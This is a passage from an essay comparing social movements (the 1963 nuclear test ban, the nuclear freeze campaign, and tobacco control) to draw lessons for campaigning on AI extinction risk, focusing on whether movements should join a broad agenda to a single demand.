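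Even if the club shrank as much as the newspaper reported, the wider agenda may not have been the cause. Karpf (2025), in *Every generation gets to recreate the environmental movement*, offers other explanations. He studies social movements and sits on the club's board, so he knows the club well but has a reason to defend it. Donations to environmental groups surged when Trump first took office but not in his second term, because the shock had worn off. Karpf thinks the club's main problem is that the volunteers who run its local chapters and elect its board have lost much of their solidarity and their habit of working together. He thinks probably more than half of that loss comes from the aftermath of the pandemic, which moved their meetings online.

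He also accuses the newspaper of confusing the club's management with its campaigns. Several of the disputes concerned staff pay, a new complaints procedure and a 2020 blog post criticising the club's founder, John Muir. These could have caused just as much bitterness in a group that campaigned only on climate. The objection is fair, but management and campaigns are not completely separate, because an organisation that commits itself to social justice will face demands to practise it at work.

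Blackford defends the broad agenda by arguing that environmental campaigns will win little if only a narrow group cares about them. Her letter gives no evidence that the agenda brought in new kinds of members. The best support for her view comes from the club's earlier history. For its first sixty years or so, the club cared almost entirely about wild land. When it took up pesticides and toxic waste in the 1960s, board member Alexander Hildebrand complained that it was losing focus, and dismissed Rachel Carson, whose book had alerted the public to pesticides, as "some woman who is not a scientist". Karpf thinks Hildebrand turned out to be wrong.

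Pesticides were an easier addition than many of the club's later causes, because people who loved wild places could see at once why poisoned rivers mattered. Energy prices and AI data centres, its newest subject, have a similar advantage because they fit within environmental politics. Blackford says the club helped raise voters' concerns about both in the November 2025 elections. A group that began with extinction risk would have to explain more about why it was taking up these issues.

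## The 1963 test ban: the nearer harm ended and the arms race went on

In the 1950s, nuclear weapons posed both a distant danger and a present harm. A nuclear war might one day kill hundreds of millions of people, and governments were already spreading radioactive dust, called fallout, across the world by testing the weapons in the open air. Campaigners built a movement on both fears, and in 1963 they got a treaty that ended most of the fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and kept building bombs.

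### Fallout in milk and teeth

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific, and the blast was almost twice as powerful as the bomb's designers had predicted. Fallout spread far beyond the expected area and gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. By 1959 strontium-90, one of the most hazardous substances in fallout, had begun to appear in American wheat and milk, as the historian Paul Boyer recounts in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984). Scientists warned of leukaemia, bone cancer and genetic damage.

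Strontium behaves chemically like calcium. Rain and snow washed it out of the sky, plants took it up from the soil, cows ate the plants, and children who drank the milk built it into their bones and teeth. It takes 28 years to lose half its radioactivity.

In December 1958 the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other citizens in St Louis, Missouri, began collecting baby teeth to find out how much strontium children had absorbed. The group's booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*, credits the idea to the biochemist Herman Kalckar, who had proposed a worldwide census of baby teeth that August. Volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and each child who sent in a tooth got a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The volunteers collected 10,000 teeth in one month of 1960. A laboratory at Washington University's dental school used a federal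 grant of $197,454 to measure the strontium.

Teeth suited this purpose because the crown of a tooth hardly changes once it has formed, so it keeps a permanent record of what the child was absorbing at the time. Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, reported the laboratory's results and a simple formula that fitted them:

strontium in the tooth = K × strontium in milk

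Both amounts are per gram of calcium, and K depends on when the tooth forms. About 32 per cent of a front baby tooth forms before birth. The mother's diet contains about 1.6 times as much strontium as milk, but only 18 per cent of it reaches the baby's tissues. The other 68 per cent of the tooth forms while a bottle-fed infant lives on milk and absorbs about 80 per cent of the milk's strontium. So K is roughly 0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 0.8 = 0.64, close to the 0.63 that Rosenthal reported.

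Strontium-90 in St Louis milk rose from almost nothing before 1950 to an average of 20 picocuries (each about two radioactive decays a minute) per gram of calcium in early 1964. It then fell to about 9 by 1967 and stayed there. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that the teeth of a child born in 1963 held about 50 times as much strontium-90 as those of a child born in 1950. The ratio is so large partly because the starting level was tiny. Rosenthal wrote that nobody yet knew what biological effects to expect.

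The highest readings came too late to influence the treaty, because children born in 1963 kept their first teeth until around 1970. Campaigners did have Louise Reiss's *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (1961), which analysed 20,439 teeth and found that they accurately reflected the strontium in children's bones. By then the forms had also gone to nearly every household with children in the St Louis area.

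### One demand for two reasons

The largest American group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), introduced itself in November 1957 with a newspaper advertisement calling on all countries to stop nuclear testing immediately. SANE argued, as quoted in Wittner's *Looking Back*, that ending tests would halt radioactive contamination and give governments "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control". A parent worried about fallout in milk and a pacifist worried about war could both support this demand without accepting anything else. But ending the fallout would give the parent everything she wanted, while the pacifist would see a test ban as only a start.

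Other campaigners made the same demand. The chemist Linus Pauling organised a petition against testing that thousands of scientists signed, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. One SANE advertisement showed the famous pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a small girl, with the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried". Women Strike for Peace began in the Washington area in 1961 and soon held demonstrations in sixty cities, in which 50,000 women took part.

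The demand appealed to people with very different politics. Speakers at SANE's 1960 rally in New York ranged from Alfred Landon, a former Republican presidential candidate, to the socialist Norman Thomas. By late 1959, according to Boyer, 77 per cent of Americans wanted to continue the pause in testing that the nuclear powers had begun the year before.

### Why the treaty left out underground tests

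Governments took years to treat the test ban as a separate demand, and tying it to other measures gave the other side more to refuse. From 1955 the Western powers would accept a ban only alongside other arms control measures, such as an end to producing material for bombs. The United States and Britain dropped that condition in January 1959. In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, insisted that a ban must come with general and complete disarmament, and he held to this until November.

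The harder problem was checking for secret tests. Instruments could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space, but the tremor from a small underground explosion looked much like an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. They eventually lowered their demand to seven visits a year, but the Soviets would allow no more than three. In July 1963 Khrushchev called for a ban that left out underground tests, which he had rejected when the Americans and British proposed it in 1962. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty within ten days of starting talks.

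The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows them underground unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. In the preamble, the three governments promised to seek an end to all tests "for all time".

President Kennedy also had to satisfy the American military. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* explains that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, would support ratification only on four conditions. One was a programme of "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests. Kennedy promised in writing to meet the conditions, which won over the Senate's Republican leader, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. Kennedy's promise to keep improving the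 weapons therefore helped the campaigners get their ban on fallout.

### How much the fear of fallout counted

Wittner, a sympathetic historian of the disarmament movement, gives campaigners much of the credit. Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023) reports that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned President Eisenhower that the "political losses" from further tests would outweigh "the slight military gains". The three nuclear powers stopped testing later in 1958. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, SANE's co-chairman, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. He met Khrushchev twice and drafted material for the speech in which Kennedy announced the Moscow talks. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, Kennedy's science adviser,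 Jerome Wiesner, later said that Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling, not the arms controllers inside government, had persuaded the president to support the treaty.

But the public had opposed testing for years without getting a treaty. The Soviet Union ended the pause in September 1961, the Americans followed two weeks later, and in 1962 the two countries ran more tests than in any other year. The missile crisis then brought them close to war, and they reached an agreement within ten months. The Congressional Research Service says the crisis led Kennedy to push harder for a ban, to reduce tension and to answer public concern about fallout. Protest is a weaker explanation for Khrushchev's change of mind, since he had no free press or elections to worry about. An essay in The New York Review of Books attributes his change of mind to the same pressures that had led the Soviets to put missiles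 in Cuba.

The treaty's terms don't settle the matter either, because the tests it banned caused most of the fallout but were also the ones each side could detect from a distance. Fear of fallout probably explains why a test ban had long been under discussion and was ready for the two leaders to take up, but the crisis better explains why they did so in 1963.

### Tests and warheads after 1963

*Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the number of tests in each year. These totals leave out the two bombs dropped on Japan:

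| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Tests up to the end of 1963 | 347 | 221 |
| Tests after 1963 | 683 | 494 |
| Most in one year, up to 1963 | 96 | 79 |
| Most in one year, after 1963 | 56 | 31 |

The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, though over a longer period, and neither matched its 1962 total again. Boyer points out that the United States held more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before (229 against 153), but the earlier period includes almost three years without any. Soviet tests fell from 138 to 75 between the same two periods.

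The world had about 34,000 nuclear warheads in 1963, according to *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The total passed 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to Kristensen and Norris (2013) in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*. Most of that growth was Soviet, since the American total peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to declassified records cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine (2010).

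Even under a complete test ban, factories could have kept copying designs that already worked. New weapons are therefore better evidence than the number of warheads of how much the exemption for underground tests contributed to the arms race. In 1971 Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, stated that without the tests conducted since 1963, the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles would have been, at best, a fraction as effective against defended targets.

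### What happened to the movement

Boyer describes a sudden collapse in antinuclear activism and public concern. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in spring 1964, and the group disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent by 1965.

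He gives several reasons for the apathy. The treaty and later agreements made the danger seem smaller, and people found the bombs hard to imagine once the explosions were out of sight. Officials promoted the benefits of nuclear power. Strategy became a subject for specialists, who argued that large arsenals would deter war. The peace movement also turned its attention to the Vietnam War.

The treaty contributed directly only to the decline in fear and in visible tests, and the missile crisis had also ended peacefully by then. The fall from 64 to 16 per cent covers six years, so we can't tell from it how much the treaty mattered. The Vietnam War can't explain the whole decline, because the student union collapsed almost a year before the war's major escalation in February 1965. In January 1964, Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was already writing that the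 treaty, the calm over Cuba and better relations with Moscow had turned public attention elsewhere.

SANE also lost its focus, much as people who warn of mission dilution would expect. At a board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons were together the ninth item on an agenda otherwise about Vietnam. Cousins and the executive director, Donald Keys, resigned in 1967 in a dispute over SANE's ties to radical antiwar groups, and in 1969 the organisation dropped "Nuclear" from its name. Meanwhile, young radicals organising in poor neighbourhoods found that residents cared much more about rubbish collection than about the arms race.

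Wittner accepts much of this. In Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, he writes that activists were exhausted and that many believed the treaty and the thaw with Moscow had ended the nuclear crisis. He differs from Boyer mainly in arguing that the treaty and its successors helped curb the arms race and prevent nuclear war. The movement revived in the late 1970s.

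### A partial win and its defence

The physicist Bernard Feld called the 1963 test ban an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster". It removed most of the harm from fallout but left the danger of nuclear war in place. It probably also reduced the pressure for further arms control, though Boyer's evidence can't separate the treaty's effect from the effects of the Vietnam War and the thaw with Moscow.

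The treaty's defenders can point first to the drop in children's exposure to fallout. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped all atmospheric testing, and the strontium in St Louis milk fell by more than half within a few years. Some fallout continued because France and China had not signed and kept testing above ground, and because some underground tests leaked. But ending most of it was worth a great deal, even if the treaty did nothing to prevent a war.

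The treaty may also have made later agreements easier. In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) called it the first concrete result of eighteen years of American effort to limit the arms race, and hoped it would lead to more. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968, limits on missiles in 1972, and a cap on the size of underground tests in 1974. The order of events doesn't prove that one agreement led to the next, and Boyer thinks these treaties did little to slow the arms race. Governments did not agree to ban all tests until 1996, and that ban has still not come into force (Arms Control Association, *The Nuclear Testing Tally*).

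Campaigners also probably could not have won a complete ban by holding out. The two sides were only four inspections a year apart, but they also disagreed about who would inspect and how large an area each inspection would cover. Any treaty then needed two-thirds of the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs had made continued underground testing a condition of their support. The Senate rejected a complete ban even in 1999, years after the Cold War had ended. Refusing the partial treaty would most likely have meant more fallout, and people who had joined the campaign to protect their children would have had good reason to feel betrayed.

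The shrinking of the movement is also weak evidence against linking the two dangers, because many of those who left after 1963 might never have joined without the fallout. If the campaigners who feared war had talked only about war, they might have had less support in the 1950s.

Governments could end the fallout without giving up nuclear weapons, because the contamination depended on where a weapon exploded, while the danger of war came from the weapons themselves and the rivalry between the countries that owned them. If underground tests had put as much strontium into milk as tests above ground did, a government that wanted to protect children would have had to stop testing altogether. An AI company could similarly move a noisy data centre away from a town that objects to it and carry on with the same AI work. A campaign is likely to win only part of what it wants when someone can remove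 the nearer harm without addressing the cause of the larger one.

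## The nuclear freeze: a broad movement with a single demand

Randall Forsberg started the next large American campaign against nuclear weapons. She was working as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm when she learned how the talks on banning underground tests had failed. According to *Calling to Halt*, a history of her campaign, she wondered why the two sides had not settled on five inspections a year, halfway between their positions. She later studied arms control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In April 1980, her own small institute and three peace groups published her proposal, the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race".

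The freeze movement asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Each side could check that the other had stopped. The two arsenals would stay roughly equal, and reductions could come later. A freeze would have stopped the weapons production and underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed, so governments could not have met the demand while continuing the arms race out of public view.

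Forsberg designed the proposal to be popular. It "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people", she said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. Peace groups had been asking the United States to stop on its own. In December 1979, she told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too, Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. The freeze also had to cover everything because a complete halt is easier to verify, Forsberg argued in *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*.

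She had first wanted peace groups to unite behind two goals, a freeze and an end to military intervention abroad. By the time of her December speech, she had dropped the second. That left a single demand, which someone who supported American policy in Central America could accept.

### Many reasons for one demand

Supporters backed the freeze for very different reasons. Physicians for Social Responsibility distributed a film about what a nuclear explosion would do to the San Francisco area. Doctors also used medical data to attack the government's plans for surviving a nuclear war, as Kemper describes in *More Than a FREEZE*. The Catholic bishops made a moral case in their 1983 letter on nuclear weapons, which condemned the arms race as a danger and as "an act of aggression against the poor". The letter called for a halt but avoided the word "freeze", which some campaigners saw as a setback,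 according to Cortright (2024) in *Peace Movements and Policy*.

Campaigners in Lincoln, Nebraska, connected Reagan's military spending with cuts to farm programmes. In Cornwall, Vermont, the freeze came up at the town meeting between items on a new furnace for the firehouse and land for a car park. One Vermont resident saw the vote as his best chance, as "one citizen", to send politicians a message.

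American unions had mostly been hawkish during the Cold War, but 25 national unions backed the freeze. The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, refused to support the California ballot measure in 1982 because it wanted the Senate to approve an existing arms treaty first. By October 1983 it supported the freeze. Forsberg's text promised large savings and listed other uses for the money, which probably appealed to unions and city councils. Supporters didn't have to agree on how to spend the savings, so someone who wanted more public housing and someone who wanted lower taxes could sign the same petition.

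### How broad the support was

Wittner and Cortright give these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Vermont town meetings, March 1982 | 159 of 180 in favour |
| Petitions delivered to the United Nations missions of both countries, 1982 | More than 2.3 million signatures |
| State ballots, autumn 1982 | Won in 9 of 10 states |
| Ballots in cities, counties and Washington, D.C., autumn 1982 | Won in all but 3 of 38 places |
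| Average of five national polls, 1983 | 72% for, 20% against |
| City councils in favour by November 1983 | More than 370 |
| House of Representatives, May 1983 | Passed by 278 votes to 149 |

About a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze in 1982, and more than 11 million people voted for it. Arizona was the only state to reject it.

Many supporters of the freeze also voted Republican. An early version was on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980, the day Reagan won the presidency. Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Reagan. Two years later California, Reagan's home state, approved the freeze by 52 per cent to 48 while electing a Republican senator, Pete Wilson, who opposed it. In a 1983 poll of evangelical Christians, a group Reagan was courting, 60 per cent favoured a freeze, according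 to Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983).

The same poll suggests that this support posed little threat to the president. Among evangelicals, 41 per cent approved of his handling of nuclear arms and 26 per cent disapproved. Among the general public, 43 per cent approved. If 72 per cent of the public wanted a freeze, at least 15 per cent must have wanted one and also approved of his handling of nuclear arms, even though he was blocking the freeze.

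Support also depended on whether people thought the freeze would favour the Soviets. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982) reported a poll in which 72 per cent backed a freeze at existing levels, but only 30 per cent would back one that gave the Soviets an advantage. Reagan's officials argued that the freeze would give them one. The word "mutual" had won over people who distrusted the Soviet Union, but many of them would withdraw their support if persuaded that the deal was unequal.

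### Attempts to widen the agenda

At the campaign's first national conference, in Washington in March 1981, some activists wanted to use the freeze to challenge militarism in general, including American intervention in poorer countries. Others thought this would drive away people who had never joined a protest. The conference chose the narrow agenda. Organisers also turned down East Coast peace groups' offers to house the campaign and put its headquarters in St Louis.

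The question came up again in California, where an early draft of the ballot measure, Proposition 12, called for moving money from nuclear weapons to social needs. Harold Willens, the businessman who financed much of the campaign, had that wording removed because polls suggested it might drive away close to 10 per cent of voters. The measure won by only four points, so even half that loss would have defeated it. This is some of the best evidence in this history for keeping a second demand out of a proposal, although it rests on a forecast of how people would have voted.

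Willens's approach also had drawbacks. His campaign spent about $2 million on advertisements, including one in which Paul Newman and Jack Lemmon played poker with matches on a floor covered in petrol. Local activists resented his control, and one complained that the money had not built networks of people who could quickly produce a hundred letters or a sit-in at a congressman's office. Skocpol made a similar criticism of the cap-and-trade campaign.

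The New York rally of 12 June 1982 made the second demand that Willens had cut from the California measure. Its official title, preserved by Pacifica Radio Archives, called for a freeze and reduction of nuclear arms and also for "a Transfer of Funds from the Military to Human Needs". The organisers timed the rally for a special session of the United Nations on disarmament, and between 700,000 and a million people came, more than at any earlier American demonstration.

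Organisers fought over how much further to go. A coalition of Black, Asian American and Hispanic groups, led by the National Black United Front, wanted the United States to disarm whether or not the Soviets did. It also wanted an end to American military aggression in Central America and to racism at home. According to HuffPost's *June 12, 1982 and Obama's Trip to Hiroshima*, which draws on a book by historian Vincent Intondi, most of the traditional peace groups on the planning committee did not want the coalition to take part. David McReynolds of the War Resisters League objected that the movement was not about civil rights or the treatment of poor Americans. John Collins, whose group had helped found the committee, thought many white activists did not know how to work with the coalition and called their movements "to a certain degree racist".

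According to Deutchman's summary of a later talk by Intondi, the dispute almost stopped the rally, but those who wanted to connect disarmament with racial justice persuaded the others, and by the day itself half the rally's leaders were Black. An organiser writing in The Nation forty years later remembered serious struggles over intervention and over who would lead, and thought the committee had not always decided well. The result was a compromise. The Daily Tar Heel (1982), a student newspaper, reported that marchers would also challenge American intervention in the third world, but the main call was still for a freeze by both sides.

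The rally drew an enormous turnout despite its wider agenda. But extra demands do less harm at a rally than on a ballot, where people who dislike them can vote no. At a rally, they can only stay home or ignore the speech. Nobody counted how many marchers came for the freeze alone.

The campaign's agenda grew again in 1987, when it merged with SANE, the group that had campaigned for the test ban. The merged organisation, which became Peace Action, took on many issues. Marullo, Pagnucco and Smith (1996), in *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, surveyed American peace groups in 1988 and 1992 and found that their frames had become broader and more radical as the movement shrank. Mission dilution would require the reverse order, with the broadening coming before the decline. The freeze campaign had already lost most of its strength before the merger, so the merger can't have caused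 the decline, although a broader agenda may have made recovery harder.

### How the campaign lost its momentum

Reagan at first attacked the freeze directly. He claimed in November 1982 that foreign agents had helped to start the movement, which the FBI's own report did not support. His staff had meanwhile been developing a subtler response. In an April 1982 memo that Maar found in the Reagan Library, the White House aide Red Cavaney advised against deriding people who believed in the freeze, since their belief might be a moral one. The administration would agree that nuclear war was terrible and present military strength as the way to prevent it. In April, Reagan also began declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". His government also proposed talks on reducing long-range weapons, which let him argue that he wanted to go further than a freeze.

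In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield that would stop incoming missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended the technology to him in July 1982 as an answer to advocates of a freeze. Few people could judge whether a shield would work, but it offered frightened voters protection without requiring them to trust the Soviet Union. In September 1983, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, which made trust even harder.

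The demand lost most of its content in Congress. The resolution grew from 16 lines in its first version to 152 in its last. Campaigners had called for an immediate halt, but the House asked the president only to decide "when and how" to pursue one. Leon Panetta, a Democrat, told both hawks and doves that "you can interpret anything you want in this resolution". A week after the House passed the resolution, Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze that November.

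Cortright, who took part in the movement, thinks the House vote still helped because news of it gave the impression that the government was adopting the movement's proposal. The votes a week later suggest that some members wanted credit for backing a popular idea without giving up a weapon. The demand was simple enough to fit on a placard, but that simplicity also made it easier for politicians to support a "freeze" while arguing over what it meant.

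The freeze was also becoming a party issue. In 1982 one group ran television advertisements against ten Republican members of Congress, as The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* reported. All the main Democratic candidates for president endorsed the freeze in 1984, and the party put it in its platform. The freeze campaign's political committee sent thousands of volunteers to help Walter Mondale, who lost heavily. Reagan had by then adopted a gentler tone and ran as a candidate of peace, so voters who wanted a freeze could choose him without feeling that they were voting for nuclear war.

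### Whether the decline was a defeat

The sociologist David Meyer attributes the movement's decline to its own influence. In his account, most people leave nuclear policy to experts and officials as long as officials seem to be managing it. When the government abandons arms control and shuts out its critics, those critics appeal to the public, and a simple demand brings many different groups together. Once officials resume talks and soften their language, protest seems less urgent and the groups drift apart. Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that this happens even if the problem remains unsolved, as long as the government looks capable of handling it.

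The timing fits Meyer's account. Reagan's language began to change in 1982, and the movement shrank after 1983 although neither country had frozen its arsenal. But the missile shield, the airliner and the 1984 defeat came in the same period, and news coverage of the movement also fell sharply after 1983. One case isn't enough to separate Meyer's account from these explanations, although the test ban movement of the 1960s declined in a similar way.

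Supporters of the movement argue that it achieved more after its decline than before. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. Wittner credits public pressure, and quotes Reagan telling his secretary of state in autumn 1983 that if "arms control remains an issue", perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled that many officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Meyer agrees that the movement helped restore arms control and that this later gave Gorbachev room for reform. His explanation of the movement's decline is compatible with the claim that it influenced policy.

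Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit. Some of Reagan's biographers believe he acted on his own long-held hatred of nuclear weapons. *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty*, by NuclearBan.US, which itself campaigns for disarmament, finds no change in American nuclear policy between 1981 and 1984. Reagan had also proposed the treaty's central bargain in 1981, before the freeze became a national movement. Although most observers at the time thought he had chosen terms the Soviets would refuse, the idea did not come from the freeze campaign.

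The movement very probably changed what Reagan said, since his staff wrote memos about how to answer it. Its effect on the treaty is harder to establish. Talks remained largely deadlocked until Gorbachev took power in March 1985. He said his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups, and he met some of their leaders, so part of the movement's influence may have come through him. European protesters, whose countries hosted the missiles, may also deserve more credit than Americans who voted for a freeze. Kemper's conclusion that neither protest nor diplomacy alone can explain the treaty seems right.

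The treaty was not a freeze, since both countries could still test nuclear weapons and build other kinds. Activists got closer to their original demand through narrower campaigns. One opposed the MX missile, which the government had planned to move around a vast area of Utah and Nevada. Ranchers, Native American communities, taxpayers' groups and the Mormon Church joined peace groups in opposing the plan, and the government dropped the plan. The campaign could have ended there, like the one for the test ban, with the local harm gone but the missile still due to be built. But peace groups went on to lobby Congress, which by 1985 had cut the number of missiles from the planned 200 to 50. The groups that feared the missile itself had their own lobbyists and members, so they could continue without the ranchers.

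The other campaign was against testing. In 1992 Congress finally passed a nine-month halt to American nuclear tests, with a complete end after 1996. President George H. W. Bush opposed the halt, but its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill that included $500 million for a physics project in his home state of Texas, and he signed the bill. The freeze campaign had kept its demand separate from other issues when it asked for votes, but its allies got the testing halt into law by combining it with unrelated spending.

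The freeze probably failed less because of its single demand than because only the president could negotiate with Moscow, and Moscow had to agree. Proposition 12 only required California's governor to write to the president. Hundreds of councils could pass resolutions, but they had no authority over nuclear weapons. Broader demands would have faced the same obstacle with fewer voters behind them. The critics in *Calling to Halt* make a stronger argument, that the campaign's wish to seem moderate left it without a militant wing, which made it easier for politicians to adopt its language and ignore its demand.

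### Extinction as a popular message

The freeze movement put the destruction of humanity at the centre of its case. Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), first published as essays in the *New Yorker*, argued that a nuclear war could end the human species. It became the best known of more than a hundred books on nuclear fear published between 1980 and 1982. In April 1982, people in 650 communities attended talks, films and vigils about nuclear war. Nearly 100 million people watched *The Day After* in November 1983, although the film showed the ruin of part of Kansas, not the end of humanity. Cavaney told his colleagues that "the potential destruction of mankind" gave the freeze moral weight with churchgoers.

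The American and British tests of AI messages, in which extinction ranked last, would not have predicted this. Part of the difference is that people in 1982 already believed in the danger. Forsberg could open her case by stating that everyone acknowledged the horror of nuclear war, because two cities had been bombed and both governments published figures about their arsenals. Someone who warns about AI first has to argue that extinction is possible. In the averaging model, a message that listeners find far-fetched can weaken a speech, but few Americans saw nuclear war that way.

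People also had someone to be angry with about the danger, and anger was the emotion associated with action in the British AI trial. Members of Reagan's administration talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war, and after about a year of his presidency a majority of people in polls thought he took risks with nuclear weapons. The freeze offered a remedy that supporters described as "small enough to be achievable, and large enough to be inspiring". A vote at a town meeting gave people something to do about the threat, which may have eased the helplessness that Benford found among peace activists.

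Even so, extinction may not have concerned people more than everyday issues did in the 1980s. Forsberg herself ranked the freeze second to the economy as a public issue, and Cavaney expected it to dominate debate at the expense of "virtually everything other than jobs". Jobs also came first in the American test of AI messages. Nobody in 1982 asked people to choose between short messages about nuclear war, unemployment and farm prices, so the movement's size does not prove that extinction was its most persuasive argument. But its size is evidence against the idea that people always turn away from a threat to everyone's life.

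The White House did not try to make *The Day After* seem less frightening. Gergen advised officials to ask how to prevent a nuclear holocaust and to answer that people should support Reagan's policy of deterrence and arms reduction. Secretary of State George Shultz made that case on television right after the film. Viewers could believe everything the film showed and still decide that a stronger arsenal would keep them safe. AI companies can respond to extinction warnings similarly, by agreeing that the danger is real and offering their own safety research as the protection.

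## Tobacco control: from the smoker's risk to harm done to others

People chose to smoke, and for years American health organisations treated the danger as the smoker's own affair. In 1957 the American Cancer Society stated that the decision to smoke "must be left to the judgment of individuals". Campaigners later won much stricter rules by arguing that smoke also harms people who did not choose to breathe it. *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change* (Nathanson, 1999) traces this change up to the mid-1990s and compares the tobacco campaign with the less successful one for gun control.

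### A risk that smokers took on themselves

In 1964 a committee advising the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The share of Americans who believed smoking causes lung cancer rose from 41 per cent in 1954 to 70 per cent in 1970, but politicians did little. In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets and barred the states from requiring a stronger one, an early case of preemption. Between 1966 and 1976 Congress exempted tobacco from five laws on consumer products and dangerous substances.

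The Cancer Society held back too, partly because its branches in tobacco-growing states feared losing donations. One official recalled that in the early 1960s the society decided to condemn cigarettes and help smokers quit, but not to attack the companies. This approach made smokers responsible for protecting themselves, so legislators could leave the matter alone.

### Non-smokers organise

In early 1971 Clara Gouin, who had been active in a local environmental movement in Maryland, invited friends to her living room to talk about other people's smoke. Her father had died of lung cancer at 57, and her friends disliked the smell of smoke in their hair and clothes. They founded the Group Against Smokers' Pollution (GASP). A local lung association gave them space, a duplicating machine and a mailing list, and by 1974 GASP's newsletter listed 56 American chapters. GASP's members began with small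 requests, such as smoke-free meeting rooms and doctors' offices.

GASP shifted the blame to smokers, such as the one at the next desk, who exposed its members to a risk they had not chosen. Even people who distrust government usually accept that it may stop one person from harming another, so this new argument gave legislators a reason to act. People also demand less proof of a danger that others impose on them. Nathanson cites a 1969 estimate that people tolerate about a thousand times more risk when they choose it themselves.

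The chapters soon turned to legislation. After California's groups narrowly lost statewide votes in 1978 and 1980, they concentrated on towns, where the tobacco companies had less influence. By 1993 more than 500 American communities regulated smoking in some way. A polling firm working for the tobacco lobby had already concluded in 1978 that the non-smokers' movement was the greatest threat to the industry's survival.

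### The evidence on second-hand smoke

GASP had campaigned for ten years before anyone published strong evidence that second-hand smoke causes cancer. In 1981 Hirayama, in *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer*, reported on 91,540 married Japanese women aged 40 or over who did not smoke. Interviewers had asked husbands and wives separately about their habits, and Hirayama then tracked deaths among the wives for 14 years. Lung cancer killed 174 of them:

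| Husband's smoking | Wives who died of lung cancer | Deaths per 100,000 wives a year | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or occasional | 32 | 8.7 | 1.00 |
| Former smoker, or 1–19 cigarettes a day | 86 | 14.0 | 1.61 |
| 20 or more a day | 56 | 18.1 | 2.08 |

The rates allow for differences in age and occupation. Marriage to a heavy smoker roughly doubled a woman's risk compared with marriage to a non-smoker. The absolute difference was small, about one extra death a year for every 10,600 wives of heavy smokers. But a woman's risk rose with the number of cigarettes her husband smoked, and his drinking made no significant difference. Both findings count against the idea that smokers' households were simply less healthy.

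Hong and Bero document in *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* that the industry tried to refute the result by producing a rival study. Independent scientists had doubts as well. *Passive smoking*, an editorial from 1986, found that most later studies gave lower figures, and that together they were consistent with an increase in risk of 20 to 50 per cent. It warned that smokers tend to marry smokers, so a few wives who hid their own smoking could create a false effect. But everyone breathes some smoke, which makes the comparison group less healthy and hides part of a real effect.

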